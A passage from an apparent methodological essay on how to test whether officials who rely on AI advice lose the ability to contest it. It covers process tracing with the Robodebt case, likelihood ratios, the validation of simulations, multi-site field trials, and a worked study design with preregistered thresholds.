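A single agency rarely provides a sample large enough to look for correlations. Political scientists who study single events often use process tracing, in which they weigh particular pieces of evidence against rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, two of which are especially useful here. A hypothesis that fails a "hoop" test can be ruled out, but passing does not prove it. "Smoking gun" evidence comes close to proving a hypothesis, though its absence does not refute it.

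One hypothesis is that some Robodebt officials knew the scheme might be unlawful and hid this. It can be true only if they had received a legal warning, and it passes this hoop test because of the 2014 advice. That proves little, because busy officials can overlook a memo. Withholding the advice from the Ombudsman is closer to a smoking gun, because officials who had merely overlooked it would have had no reason to conceal it.

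A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue. It is the probability of finding the clue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. For illustration, a legal warning might be 95 per cent likely if officials knew of the problem and 50 per cent likely if they did not. Finding a warning gives a ratio of only 1.9, but finding that there was none gives 5/50, or 0.1, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis that they knew. Concealment might be 30 per cent likely if officials knew and 3 per cent likely otherwise. Finding it gives a ratio of 10, while failing to find it gives 70/97, or about 0.7.

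These numbers depend on background knowledge, so people can disagree about them. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". An unusual knife found with a murdered horse trainer could nearly prove that the trainer had planned some harm, or it could be only slightly odd, depending on what the reader assumes about such knives. An investigator who writes down how strong a clue would be before looking for it cannot adjust that estimate afterwards to suit the result.

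### Building a simulation from fieldwork

Process tracing explains what happened in one place, but it does not show what would follow if many agencies behaved the same way for ten years. Researchers can explore that with a simulation if its rules resemble what people do, and those rules could come from fieldwork. In Allegheny, for example, researchers watched staff compare a family's score with what the caller had told them. A modeller could turn this into a rule that workers are more likely to disregard a score the less it fits the caller's account.

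The modeller then has to test the rule against data that were not used to build it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that a simulation with enough adjustable settings can fit nearly any data. Allegheny's software fault would provide a better test. The modeller could give the simulated staff the same wrong scores and check whether they caught scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high, as the real staff did. The match need not be perfect, because the observations came from a later version of the tool.

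Even a good match would not prove the rule correct, because different rules can produce the same overall pattern. Checking several patterns of different kinds makes a chance match less likely. For instance, the simulated staff should also narrow the racial gap that the tool would produce on its own.

Some researchers now use language models instead of written rules to simulate people, instructing each model to play a particular person. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most researchers ran their simulation only once, although the same prompt can produce a different result each time.

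Believable text is weak evidence that a simulation works. Researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a change in the platform would affect users, but many check only whether the simulated posts resemble real ones. When one simulation of Reddit was compared with human behaviour, its agents followed the crowd more strongly than people do. Testing a simulation against data that wasn't used to build it is also less reliable with language models, because their training text may already describe the outcome. An agent that plays a country before a world war may choose the country's actual allies because the model was trained on accounts of the war.

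Later research suggests that these problems remain. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that agents tend to converge on an "average persona", and that most studies of variation among agents find less than in human populations. A simulation of how officials respond to AI advice could therefore leave out the one stubborn person in ten on whom an office may depend to spot mistakes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such audits before simulations are used to support scientific claims.

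Larooij and Törnberg see some promise in language models, which might represent the stories and shared meanings that simple rules omit. But a researcher can usually find out why a one-line rule produced a surprising result, which is harder to do with a language model.

### Long studies at many sites

Fieldwork at one office cannot show which of its habits are typical. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes large field tests of AI systems, because standard benchmarks measure a system's immediate output and not its later effects on the people who use it. Hundreds or thousands of participants would use a system repeatedly over days or weeks. Researchers would randomise and blind the comparisons where possible, and collect behaviour logs as well as survey answers. Schwartz and colleagues warn that even results from thousands of people do not automatically support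 conclusions about democracy or the workforce.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a planned centre for such work, called FRAME, at Virginia State University. Panels of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks while software logged whether they used the AI's advice, overrode it or returned to their old way of working. Repeated rounds could reveal slow changes, such as growing deference to the system. The logs would also determine how simulated users behave, much as fieldwork could determine the rules in a model. The proposal reports no results and does not specify exact formulas for its measures. Sponsors would pay for trials but, according to Schwartz and Waters, would not control the methods or the decision to publish.

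A few weeks is probably too short for a professional skill to fade, and panel members don't have a backlog, a manager or citizens waiting for an answer. FRAME could recruit civil servants, but it would recreate their work in a test environment and would not use their employers' internal data. To study how an institution changes, researchers would need agencies that agree to take part for years, use the same measures, and randomly assign which offices get a system first. Robodebt suggests that the agencies also must not choose which records the researchers see.

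### Testing one claim from start to finish

Such a study could test, for example, whether officials who rely on AI advice gradually lose the ability to contest it, and whether this makes an agency less responsive to citizens. Suppose a benefits agency with 80 offices (the numbers here are illustrative) is about to introduce an AI system that recommends whether to grant hardship payments. Forty offices, chosen at random, start now, and the others wait three years.

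Researchers spend a month observing each of eight offices before the launch, and return every year. They watch what officials do when the advice looks wrong. An official may accept bad advice because she does not see the mistake, or because overriding it requires a manager's signature. In the second case she has not lost any ability, and a simpler form might solve the problem.

Every quarter, all officials in both groups also review 20 closed cases with the AI's advice attached. Specialists have agreed on the right answer to each case. The officials know that some of the advice is wrong, because the claim being tested is about whether they can still check it. Hidden test cases would instead show whether they bother to check. Nobody's payment depends on the results, so this avoids the ethical problem of deliberately repeating Allegheny's software fault.

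Auditors take a random sample of people who challenged a decision with valid evidence that it was wrong, and count how many got it corrected within 60 days. They also re-examine decisions that nobody challenged, to estimate how many people accept a mistake. The correction rate measures responsiveness more directly than overall accuracy does. Suppose 8 per cent of decisions were wrong before the launch and the agency corrected 70 per cent of them, leaving 2.4 per cent of all decisions wrong. If the AI system cuts errors to 5 per cent but the agency then corrects only 40 per cent of them, 3 per cent stay wrong.

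**Simulation.** Let c be the share of wrong advice that officials catch when asked to look, c₀ the share they caught before the launch, and r the share of advice they accept in daily work without checking. Each quarter

new c = c + k × (c₀ × (1 − r) − c)

so skill drifts, at speed k, towards a level that depends on how much checking officials still do. Observation supplies r, and the first year of test cases in half of the AI offices supplies k. If c₀ is 60 per cent, r is two-thirds and k is 0.05, officials will catch 53 per cent of wrong advice after one year and 42 per cent after three. In an office that leaves only a third of advice unchecked, they will still catch 51 per cent after three years. The modeller publishes these forecasts after the first year, then compares them with later results from the offices that did not supply k.

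The simulation can also show how a modest loss of skill affects the whole agency. Suppose one official checks a piece of wrong advice and, after a challenge, an equally skilled colleague checks it again. If each has an independent chance c of catching the mistake, it gets past both with probability (1 − c)². When c falls from 60 to 42 per cent, a drop of less than a third, this probability more than doubles, from 16 to 34 per cent.

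**Thresholds.** The researchers publish the following thresholds before the launch. The first two rows compare the AI offices with the others after three years.

| Measure | Supports the claim | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice caught in test cases | At least 10 points lower | The margin of error excludes a 10-point loss |
| Valid challenges corrected within 60 days | At least 5 points lower | The margin of error excludes a 5-point loss |
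| Order of events in AI offices | Skill declines before corrections do | Corrections decline just as much where skill holds up |
| Forecasts for offices not used to set k | Within 3 points on average, with larger losses where officials check less | Losses unrelated to how much officials check |

Results that fall between the two columns are inconclusive, and the study needs many offices to keep that middle range narrow. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, changes in skill vary between offices with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 12 offices in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so an observed loss of 5 points would not rule out a true loss of 10. With 40 offices in each group, the margin is about 3.5 points, so the same result would rule out a true loss of 10. Testing more officials in the same 12 offices would help much less, because the variation between offices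 would remain.

The clearest result against the claim would be that officials accept most advice unchecked for three years, yet still catch as many errors as the comparison group when asked to look for them. If officials never came to rely on the system, the study would not have tested the claim. If their skill declined but their corrections did not, only the part of the claim about responsiveness would fail.

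The agency's correspondence could contain clues about individual offices. A series of letters in which officials admit that they cannot explain a decision would be nearly conclusive evidence if the same officials had explained similar decisions before the launch.

### Adding findings that may overlap

Likelihood ratios also show how far several findings together should change someone's mind. Suppose someone gives the claim a 20 per cent chance before the study, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The test cases then show a loss of skill, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the audit shows fewer corrections, with a ratio of 2. If the findings are independent, the new odds are

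0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5

which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. Independence here means that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one finding to predict the other.

If the auditors had only reused the test scores, their finding would add no evidence. The odds would be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability 43 per cent. Many real findings overlap in part. If the audit's ratio drops from 2 to 1.3 once the test result is known, the probability is 49 per cent.

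It can be hard to tell when one piece of evidence only repeats another. Ministers treated the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt as independent support for the scheme's legality, but the department had misled the Ombudsman, so the report added almost nothing to the department's own assurances.

People who start with different opinions will still disagree after the study. If the two findings are independent, someone who began at 5 per cent should move to 24 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent should move to 86 per cent. But they can agree on the likelihood ratios in advance, so that neither can dismiss an unwelcome result as uninformative.

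### Advice from systems that nobody has built

Even very strong results would apply only to the AI system that the agency used. The value of k describes how skill fades with that system's advice, and a later system might tailor its arguments to each official in a way that no one in the study had encountered. If a system became better than the specialists at judging claims, they might no longer be able to tell which advice was wrong, and the test would have no reliable answers. In the gradual disempowerment argument, AI replaces the officials, so there would be no officials to test.

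Shan and Williamson hold that extending a causal claim to a new setting requires evidence that the same mechanism operates there. Researchers cannot observe a mechanism in a system that does not exist, but they can look for a trend across existing systems. For example, the agency could give half of the AI offices a more accurate version. If skill faded faster in those offices, that would support concern about better systems, but researchers would still be assuming that the trend continues beyond the versions tested.

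The agency could also repeat the test cases whenever it changed the system, at little cost once specialists had written them. After the three years, it would still need a few offices without AI advice as a comparison group for the next version.
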